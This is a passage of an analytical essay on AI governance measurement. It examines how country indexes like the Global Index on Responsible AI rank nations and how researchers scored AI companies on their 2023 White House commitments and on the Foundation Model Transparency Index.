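Coverage also differs by topic. Seventy-two countries have a framework on retraining workers for an economy with AI, while 39 have one that protects workers from harm by AI, for example when software helps decide whom to dismiss. Governments are more willing to set rules for others than for themselves. Fifty-eight percent of countries have a framework on the transparency of AI systems, but only 18% have one that requires the government to disclose its own algorithms, and 26% have one on fair and accountable government purchasing of AI.

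The difference between richer and poorer countries is largest for binding rules. Where a framework covers a topic, it is binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. One exception is the Kyrgyz Republic, which adopted a digital code in 2025 that lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Its policy score of 54.8 is higher than that of the United States (51.1) or Canada (46.3).

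Much of the recent growth in binding rules comes from one regulation. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the 2024 and 2026 editions. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of them because the index counts the Act separately for each of the 21 member states it covers. The Global South accounts for nine. It is reasonable to count the 51 gains, since they represent new legal rules for a large population, but they result from one legislative decision and do not show that 21 governments independently chose to regulate AI.

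People disagree about why poorer countries rely on voluntary measures. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword that these countries have the legal skill but lack bargaining power, because they depend on technology that others control. In another foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme gives more weight to money, infrastructure and technical staff. A supporter of the innovation standard could add that voluntary guidance may be a sensible choice for a country that wants investment, rather than a shortfall. The index data fit all three explanations, but the scoring conflicts with the third because it treats a binding law as better than guidance wherever the other components are equal.

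The overall scores of the two editions can't be compared to measure progress because the method changed so much. The first edition had 19 thematic areas in three dimensions and used general conditions to adjust other scores. Adeleke and colleagues therefore compare only equivalent kinds of evidence, such as whether a framework exists on a topic.

The average number of topics with a framework rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Adams and colleagues report these changes as increases of 83% and 35%, which suggests that poorer countries are catching up, but the Global South's percentage is higher because it started from such a low base.

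### Readiness and governance

A government can be well prepared to use AI but do little to protect the people it uses AI on. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) makes a similar distinction between indexes on development and adoption and those on governance and responsibility. The first group includes the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and the second includes the Global Index on Responsible AI. A few broad indexes, including Stanford University's AI Index Report, belong to both.

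The Oxford Insights index scores 195 governments on their ability to use AI for public benefit. Its 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Because governance is only one of the six, a country that doubled its computing capacity and trained thousands of engineers would improve its readiness even if nobody gained a right to challenge an automated decision. The ACLU would not consider that progress, unlike someone who mainly wants governments to adopt AI quickly and well.

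The OECD.AI Index combines the two ideas. The OECD (2026) built it from 28 indicators to track how far its member countries have implemented its Recommendation on AI. The indicators cover research, infrastructure, the policy environment, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. "Implementation" here means more than carrying out a particular law, because a country can implement the Recommendation by strengthening its AI industry. According to the OECD's *AI Index* page, the index is not meant to rank countries.

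The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation) comes closer to measuring governance in the narrow sense. It began with 14 countries in February 2024 and now covers 40, using 43 indicators. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes it as a comparison of legal frameworks, institutional capacity and safeguards for society. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research group, has reported every year since 2021 on whether countries' AI policies and practices fit democratic values. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top.

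The newest of these methods is the evaluation framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026. They designed it around seven countries and the EU but have not yet published complete scores for any of them. It evaluates only the provisions of official documents.

| Index or framework | Coverage | What it measures | Where it stops on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | 135 countries and jurisdictions | Rights-based AI policy, civil society and general conditions | Implementation, plus documented misuse by governments |
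| OECD.AI Index (2026) | OECD members | Progress on the OECD's AI Recommendation, including the strength of national AI ecosystems | Implementation, in a broad sense |
| AGILE Index | 40 countries | Legal frameworks, institutional capacity and safeguards | Implementation |
| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | 195 governments | Ability to use AI for public benefit | Implementation, plus government adoption of AI |
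| AI and Democratic Values Index (2025) | 80 countries | Fit between AI policies and practices and democratic values | Implementation, plus some government practice |
| Framework by Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) | Designed around seven countries and the EU | Content of official policy documents | Output |

None of these indexes shows whether a rule changed what companies do, or whether people are better off because of it. Some include facts about behaviour, such as how widely a government uses AI, but do not trace that behaviour back to a rule. Adeleke and colleagues say that their index assesses neither the effectiveness of governance measures nor the effects of AI systems on rights. To assess these, they would have needed evidence from inside companies and an estimate of what would have happened without each rule, for 135 countries and 17 topics.

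The indexes also fit some ideas of progress better than others. Someone who worries most about severe harm from frontier AI would find little to use in the Global Index on Responsible AI, because safety and security is one of its 17 policy topics and determines 3% of the raw score. Two indexes presented as measures of governance can also give weight to different things. China ranks 42nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI but second in a governance index from a Chinese research body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026).

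### An alternative to one number

Prabhakar and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by separating different judgements. Their framework has 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, effectiveness and feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic effects. The first category covers severe risks much more fully, with criteria on safety standards, red-teaming, human intervention and the containment of AI systems.

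An evaluator first makes a dated list of every official instrument that counts, so nobody can add a favourable document after seeing a weak result. They then score each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 and cite the provision that supports the score. A 1 means a proper search found nothing, a 2 means the documents mention the issue vaguely, a 3 means they contain a concrete but incomplete provision, a 4 means the provision is clear, and a 5 means it is fully specified.

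If the evaluator cannot establish whether a provision exists, for instance because a document is not available in a language they can read, the item is "not scorable" and is left out of the average. The Global Index on Responsible AI has no such category for its policy topics, so a topic with no recorded evidence gets zero whether the government did nothing or did not publish what it did.

Legal force has its own sub-criterion. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 for it, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get a 2. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that the 2 does not measure the quality of the Singaporean guidance or its influence on companies.

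This method would show the difference between the two invented countries that a tied score would hide. The country with the unimplemented law would score high on legal force but low on institutional capacity, because its law gives no body a mandate. The country with the guideline would score low on legal force. Its three initiatives would help only to the extent that official documents described who ran them and with what authority and money.

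The framework still allows an overall score, which again raises the problem of how to weight its parts. By default, each category counts for 20%, split equally among its criteria. Privacy, one of four criteria on users' rights, therefore counts for 5% of the total, and enforceability, one of six on effectiveness, counts for 3.3%. Prabhakar and colleagues call equal weighting a transparent baseline and do not claim that every question matters equally. They advise readers to start with the category results.

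They also acknowledge that a review of documents may underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules, and overrate a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces. Different evaluators may read the same provision differently, so they want at least two people to score each country independently and to publish how closely their scores matched before they discussed them. Nobody has yet done this for a complete set of national documents. Comparing the scores later with enforcement records, incident data and complaints would begin to show whether countries with better policies on paper also get better results.

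## Can country rankings be trusted, and do they change what governments do?

An index depends on choices about weights, scales and averaging that other reasonable people would have made differently. A ranking is reliable if countries keep roughly the same places when those choices change. A reliable ranking can still lack validity if the index measures the wrong thing.

### How much do ranks depend on the formula?

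Adeleke and colleagues tested the Global Index on Responsible AI by recalculating its ranking from the same evidence under 47 models. Forty-two of the models are the possible combinations of seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights (published, equal and random) and two kinds of average. The other five use only the order of countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

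The kind of average made a large difference. An arithmetic average, which the published index uses, lets a high score in one area fully make up for a low score in another. A geometric average multiplies the scores, so a very low one pulls the result down further. A single zero would reduce the whole product to zero, so Adeleke and colleagues add 50 to each score first and subtract 50 at the end. With the published weights, the formula is:

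geometric score = (policy + 50)^0.6 × (civil society + 50)^0.1 × (enabling conditions + 50)^0.3 − 50

The table shows three methods applied to the overall policy, civil society and enabling conditions scores of South Africa and Libya, which are next to each other in the published ranking.

| Method | South Africa | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average, published weights | 29.7 | 29.2 |
| Geometric average, published weights | 26.4 | 28.6 |
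| Arithmetic average, equal weights | 39.1 | 22.5 |

Libya moves ahead under the geometric average because South Africa's policy score is very low. With equal weights, South Africa leads by almost 17 points, because civil society and enabling conditions make up two thirds of the total instead of 40%.

Statistics cannot settle which method is right. Someone who thinks good courts are no substitute for rules on AI has a reason to prefer the geometric average. Adeleke and colleagues keep the arithmetic one partly because AI policy is so new that many countries still score zero on several topics, and a geometric average would penalize them heavily.

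They also publish an interval of ranks for each country.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Libya | 78 | 77 to 96 |

Norway's first place is secure under these models. The published formula favors China, whose published rank is close to the best it gets under the models, and disadvantages South Africa, whose published rank is close to its worst. Ranks are most stable at the top and bottom of the list. Under the models with linear scales, about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer, and about two thirds moved by ten or fewer.

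Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They come from 15 models that all use arithmetic averages, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. They also don't account for errors in the evidence, such as a law that a researcher missed or misread.

Adeleke and colleagues also removed one indicator at a time. Removing low-carbon electricity moved countries the most places in total.

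### Why do AI indexes disagree?

In *Are we ready for AI?*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2025) compared seven indexes of AI or digital readiness and governance. The table gives the ranks he collected for three countries, using the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI.

| Index | Countries ranked | Estonia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI vibrancy | 36 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
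| AGILE | 40 | Not covered | 1 | 34 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| Tortoise Media AI capacity | 83 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 6 | 32 | 25 |
| Oxford Insights AI readiness | 183 | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| IMF AI preparedness | 191 | 5 | 29 | 65 |

Levy Yeyati measures disagreement partly by the gap between a country's best and worst ranks, which is 61 places for India, 31 for China and 30 for Estonia, but only 12 for the United Kingdom and 4 for the United States. These gaps are hard to interpret because the lists differ so much in length. Stanford ranks 36 countries and Tortoise Media ranks 83, so Estonia's rank of 32nd on both puts it near the bottom of Stanford's list but in the upper half of Tortoise Media's. India ranks 65th on one list, which would be impossible on Stanford's.

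His correlations avoid this problem because each one uses scores, and only for countries that both indexes cover. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47 for five of the indexes, and 0.33 once he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Individual pairs ranged from 0.93 (Oxford Insights and the IMF) to −0.44 (the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford).

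Much of this disagreement is harmless because the indexes measure different things. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country, so a country can be vibrant without having strong legal protections. The tool also lets users change the weights, which seems a sensible response to disagreement about what matters.

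But indexes also differ when they measure the same subject. Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 0.58 between indexes' measures of innovation and research. Their governance measures vary even more. The governance score in the Global Index on Responsible AI has a correlation of 0.79 with Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics, but −0.32 with AGILE's score for the governance environment. A government that dislikes its rank in one index can therefore often find a better one in another.

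### What do governance indicators measure?

Researchers have argued for years about the validity of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. The dispute matters here partly because the Global Index on Responsible AI takes its rule-of-law figures from them. The indicators cover more than 200 economies and combine 35 surveys and expert assessments into six scores, including regulatory quality and control of corruption. The underlying data record how households, companies and experts perceive a country's governance.

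In 2009 the scholar Melissa Thomas argued that the indicators lacked "construct validity", an idea from psychology. A measure with construct validity must have a definition grounded in theory. It must also correlate with things that are related to it under that theory, and not with things that are unrelated.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, replied in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* (2009) that this was the wrong test. They noted that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so anyone who measures it has to propose one. They added that Thomas could have built a rival measure and shown that it gave different results, but she had not done so.

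They also argued that the test is circular, and gave a deliberately silly example. Suppose someone theorizes that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. The Bank's corruption indicator would fail the test because its correlation with alphabetical order is only −0.06, while a "measure" based on the Bank's three-letter country codes would pass with a correlation of 0.85. The same problem can arise with a reasonable theory. If researchers choose the corruption measure that best matches national income, they cannot use it to test whether corruption affects development.

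Kaufmann and colleagues are right about the circularity, but researchers could test an indicator's validity without relying on the disputed theory, for example by comparing corruption scores with audits of missing public money. It also seems fair to expect an indicator's publishers to show that it works, rather than leave all the testing to its critics.

Another dispute was about sources that rely on similar data or reports. GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* summarizes the creators' answer that sources may agree because they are accurate. But sources that copy one another's mistakes would also agree. The correlation of 0.93 between Oxford Insights and the IMF could likewise reflect either accuracy or shared mistakes.

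The World Bank's indicators give a margin of error for every score, a practice most AI rankings could usefully copy. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, report that 54% of scores rose between 2004 and 2024, but only about 7% rose by enough for the margins of error in the two years not to overlap. About 6% fell by that much. The test is demanding, but the results suggest that two decades of governance reform produced few changes large enough for the indicators to detect. Jiang and colleagues say that the indicators are not designed to evaluate particular reforms.

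### The end of Doing Business

Doing Business, another World Bank product, ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

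China was on course for 85th place in the 2018 edition. According to press coverage quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, attempts to raise its rank included adding Hong Kong's data to its scores. When these attempts failed, staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China ranked 78th in the published edition, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021).

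According to the Press Herald, the investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to make changes. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the ranking on 16 September 2021.

The data concerned laws, procedures and taxes, which sound more objective than perceptions, but this did not protect them from manipulation. Jiang and colleagues argue that perceptions are harder to manipulate, since a government cannot raise its score just by changing the particular policies that an index tracks. The Global Index on Responsible AI relies mostly on documents, so it needs other safeguards. Adeleke and colleagues archive the evidence, log every revision and publish the scoring script. An outsider who checked these records could therefore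 question a suspicious number.

### What do rankings do to governments?

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have found that governments respond to rankings. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they studied the US State Department's annual grades for countries' efforts against human trafficking. Governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime after the State Department began reporting on them, and poor grades added to the pressure. Some of this effect may come from the threat of losing US aid, which can be cut for countries with the lowest grade.

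Doing Business had no formal penalty of that kind. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to their public ranks, in some cases by reorganizing parts of the bureaucracy. India ran a campaign across several ministries and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The World Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so the rise is weak evidence about conditions for companies in the rest of the country.

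Whether such influence is good depends on what an index rewards. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) accuses Doing Business of pushing governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards. A supporter of deregulation might welcome many of those reforms. The Global Index on Responsible AI rewards binding law, so the same person could object to it as the Oakland Institute objected to Doing Business.

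Rankings can also lose their meaning once governments try to climb them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Under the scoring formula of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, a government could get a policy score of 68 without creating any legal duties. It would need to publish a thorough but voluntary guideline and run three training workshops on each of the 17 policy topics. That score would be just below Norway's 71 and well above the 51 of the United States.

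No government is known to have done this, but something similar has happened in other fields. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe governments that copy the form of successful institutions without their function. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that have evolved to look dangerous. A country can set up an anti-corruption agency that resembles Denmark's best institutions on paper and win praise and funding from donors, while the agency prosecutes almost nobody.

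The evidence on AI is thinner. Levy Yeyati believes that some governments "invest for the index". He cites Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy, which aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI, and says the United Arab Emirates set up high-profile AI ministries partly to rise in innovation rankings. He also mentions Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out, but he calls that evidence anecdotal. A target rank could also reflect real ambition, and a ministry created for show may later do useful work.

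These findings are compatible because making trafficking a crime is an output. Rankings seem able to increase outputs, whether or not police, companies or agencies then behave differently.

### When a new method looks like progress

A country's rank can also change because the index's method changed. The table compares the ranks that Levy Yeyati collected from the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI with those in the 2026 edition.

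| Country | 2024 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 |
| United States | 5 | 27 |
| Estonia | 6 | 10 |
| India | 25 | 46 |
| China | 32 | 42 |

The United States' fall of 22 places may partly reflect a real decline in AI governance, since President Trump revoked Biden's order during the second study period. But the method also changed between editions. For example, work by universities and companies earned credit in the first edition, while only work by civil society organisations counts in the second. The two ranks alone cannot show how much of the fall came from each cause.

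Changes in method can also create apparent progress. The first edition recorded at most one government initiative per topic, while the second records up to three per framework. A country that ran the same three programmes throughout would go from one recorded initiative to three. To avoid this error, Adeleke and colleagues compare only whether a country had at least one initiative.

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, apologized to Chile because its fall in the bank's Doing Business ranking had come mostly from changes in method rather than worse business conditions.

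The Bank handled the 2025 revision of its governance indicators better. Jiang and colleagues recalculated every score back to 1996 with the new method, so readers can compare scores across years. They also calculated how much of the change in the 2023 scores came from new data sources and definitions, and how much from the new way of combining them. The new sources and definitions accounted for more of the change in five of the six indicators. Repeating this analysis for the Global Index on Responsible AI would show whether the United States really fell.

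### Which comparisons can a reader make?

| Comparison | Example | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries with intervals far apart | Germany (6 to 8) and the United States (21 to 33) | Yes, for a reader who accepts the index's idea of good governance and its use of arithmetic averages |
| Two neighbours in a ranking | South Africa and Libya | No, because the order depends on the formula |
| One country in two editions | The United States, 5th and then 27th | Only if the publisher has recalculated the older scores with the new method |
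| One country in two indexes | China, 1st in AGILE and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI | Only after limiting both lists to the same countries and checking what each index measures |
| A country before and after a new law | A rise of ten places | No, because other countries and the method may have changed too |

One country can consistently rank above another even when their intervals overlap. For example, both could move by 20 places across the models while the first stays ahead in every model. The share of models in which the first country ranks higher would be a better way to compare the two than their intervals.

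Simple counts avoid some of these problems because they do not use weights or averages. But the finding that 39 countries have a framework protecting workers from harm by AI still depends on what the researchers accepted as a framework and whether they found every one.

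## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

Country indexes contain little information about how AI companies behave, but researchers have also scored companies. The promises companies made to the Biden White House are a useful case because they were early, public and written.

Sixteen companies made essentially the same eight promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

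| Promise | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models, internally and with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information on risks with governments and other companies, and join a forum on safety standards |
| Model weight security | Keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, limit staff access and look for insider threats |
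| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties |
| Content provenance | Develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children and empower trust and safety teams |
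| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens learn about AI |

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by then, including GPT-4. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's best model at the time. The companies intended to follow the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The text did not specify how much testing was enough, and the White House set up no system for checking what companies did.

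### How the study scored the companies

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divides the eight promises into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from their text, and gives every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company's score is the share of indicators it satisfies.

Promises with more indicators count more toward the score. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the score, while third-party reporting has two and makes up 7%. If each promise counted equally, the average score would be 49% instead of 53%.

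Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed themselves, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first collected documents such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed, and checked the pages it found. They included evidence up to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they scored each company on its flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

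Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Two people who each gave a 1 to about half the cases at random would agree about half the time, so the actual rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The vague wording of the promises was a major reason for the disagreements.

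### Red-teaming at OpenAI and Apple

The red-teaming promise shows how the rubric works. It has three indicators, and OpenAI satisfied all of them while Apple satisfied none.

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Tests by its own staff that cover misuse, societal risks and national security | 1: the document OpenAI published on o1's safety describes such tests | 0: Apple's technical report describes manual and automatic red-teaming but not the risks it covered |
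| External red-teaming | An organised exercise with independent experts, including what they did | 1: OpenAI set up a network of outside experts | 0: Apple mentions outside participants but gives too little detail |
| Coverage of risks | Tests for every type of risk named in the promise | 1: the o1 document covers them all | 0: no evidence found |

Apple got zero even though its own report describes some red-teaming. Salesforce also got zero on all three indicators, although it had reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones. Both companies scored zero because they disclosed too little about what the tests involved.

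The rubric was more generous on external red-teaming. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event. The companies had promised to develop a detailed testing regime for all major releases within the promise's scope, and taking part in one event is weak evidence that they did.

### The results

In the latest version of the study, dated September 2025, the average score is 53.3%. OpenAI comes first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple is last with 13.3%.

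| Promise | Average | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 25% |
| Model weight security | 23% | 67% | 0% |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Content provenance | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |

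Other versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues give slightly different averages, with 52% in one abstract and 54% in another. The latest abstract also gives 17% for model weight security, while the detailed results give 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data analysis software. The abstract counts it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed results give it full marks by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Among the other 15 companies, ten scored zero and the average was about 18%.

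Default points also explain much of the high score for content provenance. Eight companies got all four points automatically because their flagship models did not produce sound or images. The eight companies whose models did produce them still averaged about 84%, which is a good result even without the default points.

Companies earned 36 of their 256 points on indicators that did not apply to them. They satisfied 220 of the other 444 indicators, or just under 50%. Palantir earned half of its 14 points on indicators that did not apply to it, and leaving those indicators out would lower its score from 47% to 30%.

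The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the September group and 13.3% for Apple, which signed only five months before the study period ended. Signing early probably did not cause the higher scores. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, below the September average. The other six July signatories are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74.4%.

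Some of the Forum members' lead comes from the rubric, because membership earned a company one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a group that shares information on risks. Those two points account for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the first group of companies to sign fitted the promises better. That seems likely, because the White House began with the companies that were building the most capable models.

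### Does a low score mean a broken promise?

A company can keep a promise without publishing any evidence. Google got a zero for model weight security because the researchers found no information about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models, though it very likely did protect them. A company that protects its weights well and keeps the details secret gets the same score as one that does nothing.

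The rubric can also give too much credit. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because a policy document indicated that it had a programme for this. The rubric does not test whether the programme would catch an employee copying the model weights, so a weak programme would earn the same point if the company described it well.

The rubric also credits good steps without subtracting points for conduct that works against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but this did not affect the score.

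The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than the 53% score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have acted without saying so, and that only the promise on public reporting required publication. They still consider public evidence a fair basis for the scores, partly because the companies made their promises publicly and had expressed support for transparency. They add that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. This argument is good for basic facts, such as whether an insider threat programme exists, because disclosing them gives a thief very little help. Describing how the programme works might help a thief a lot.

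The scores come closest to measuring compliance for public reporting, because the companies promised to publish this information. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, and 15 reported inappropriate uses. But only five published safety evaluations that met the rubric's standard, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

Even here, a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The rubric required safety evaluations to cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons or child safety. The promise mentioned dangerous capabilities, but only to the extent that disclosure was responsible. Microsoft got a zero for its Phi-4 evaluations, which did not cover such weapons. Phi-4 is also a small model and was probably less powerful overall than GPT-4, in which case the July text did not cover it.

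A better test would need evidence from inside the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, fit each company's role and include a way for the public to verify them. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish an account of what they did about each promise and what they would have done anyway.

### What did the promises add?

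Some signatories were already doing what they promised. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the promises. Anthropic had published research on red-teaming its own models in 2022. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, and the study gives it a point for that programme.

The study searched for evidence from January 2023 onward, so the scores include conduct from before the promises. Two of Meta's points rest on even older documents, from 2022, and one of Salesforce's rests on a document from 2019. Including this earlier evidence is reasonable if the question is whether a company's conduct matched the promises, but the scores cannot show how much the promises changed that conduct.

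Four of the July signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month, having promised to establish or join such a forum. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. No other company met the indicator on sharing information with government. The access agreements are stronger evidence of a change in conduct, because the institute did not exist when the companies made their promises, whereas the Forum appeared so soon afterwards that its founders must have been planning it already.

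Defenders say the promises were meant to spread good practices and prepare the way for rules. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people told Transformer that the promises were a good first step, that they were faster and more flexible than legislation, and that they let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies.

The evidence that practices spread is mixed. In 2024, for an article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The eight companies that signed in September are a better test of whether practices spread beyond the leading developers. Only one of them, Nvidia, satisfied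 the indicator on internal red-teaming, and none satisfied the indicator on covering every named risk.

It is more plausible that the promises prepared the way for later rules. Executive Order 14110, issued three months after the first group of companies signed, also dealt with red-teaming. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks. The White House also seems to have learned from the first attempt. Its 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms, which is one of the improvements that Wang and colleagues recommend. But similar wording does not prove that the later texts depended on the earlier one, since officials might have written much the same rules without it.

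Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their scores can't be used to estimate the promises' effect. Researchers could have estimated it by scoring both the signatories and similar developers that did not sign, in 2022 and again in 2024. If the signatories had improved faster, the promises would have been a likely reason.

### Did companies become less transparent after 2024?

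Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored developers repeatedly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, publishing three editions since October 2023. Each uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The index is not independent of the White House study, because Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both and the study borrowed its method from the index.

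The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to 40.69 and describes this as a reversal of the earlier progress.

In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. The public learned more, but companies did not necessarily behave differently. Several, for example, gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

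Much of the fall in the average score in 2025 came from a change in the companies covered. The 2024 edition scored 14 companies and the 2025 edition scored 13, but only nine were in both.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 58 |
| The nine companies in both editions, in 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine companies, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in the 2025 edition | 41 |

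About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from companies joining or leaving the index. The four newcomers scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. They may never have been more transparent, so their low scores aren't evidence that they became less so.

The nine companies that stayed lost about six points on average, and even this smaller fall is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition added indicators and raised the standard for several others, so a company could publish the same information in both years and still lose points.

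Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to compile the information for them. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only five, so the loss of cooperation does not fully explain the lower scores. Refusing to take part is also a change in conduct, though a milder one than withdrawing information from the public.

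There is direct evidence that some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. But IBM's rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, and the company Writer also improved. Transparency seems to have declined at several of the largest developers, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

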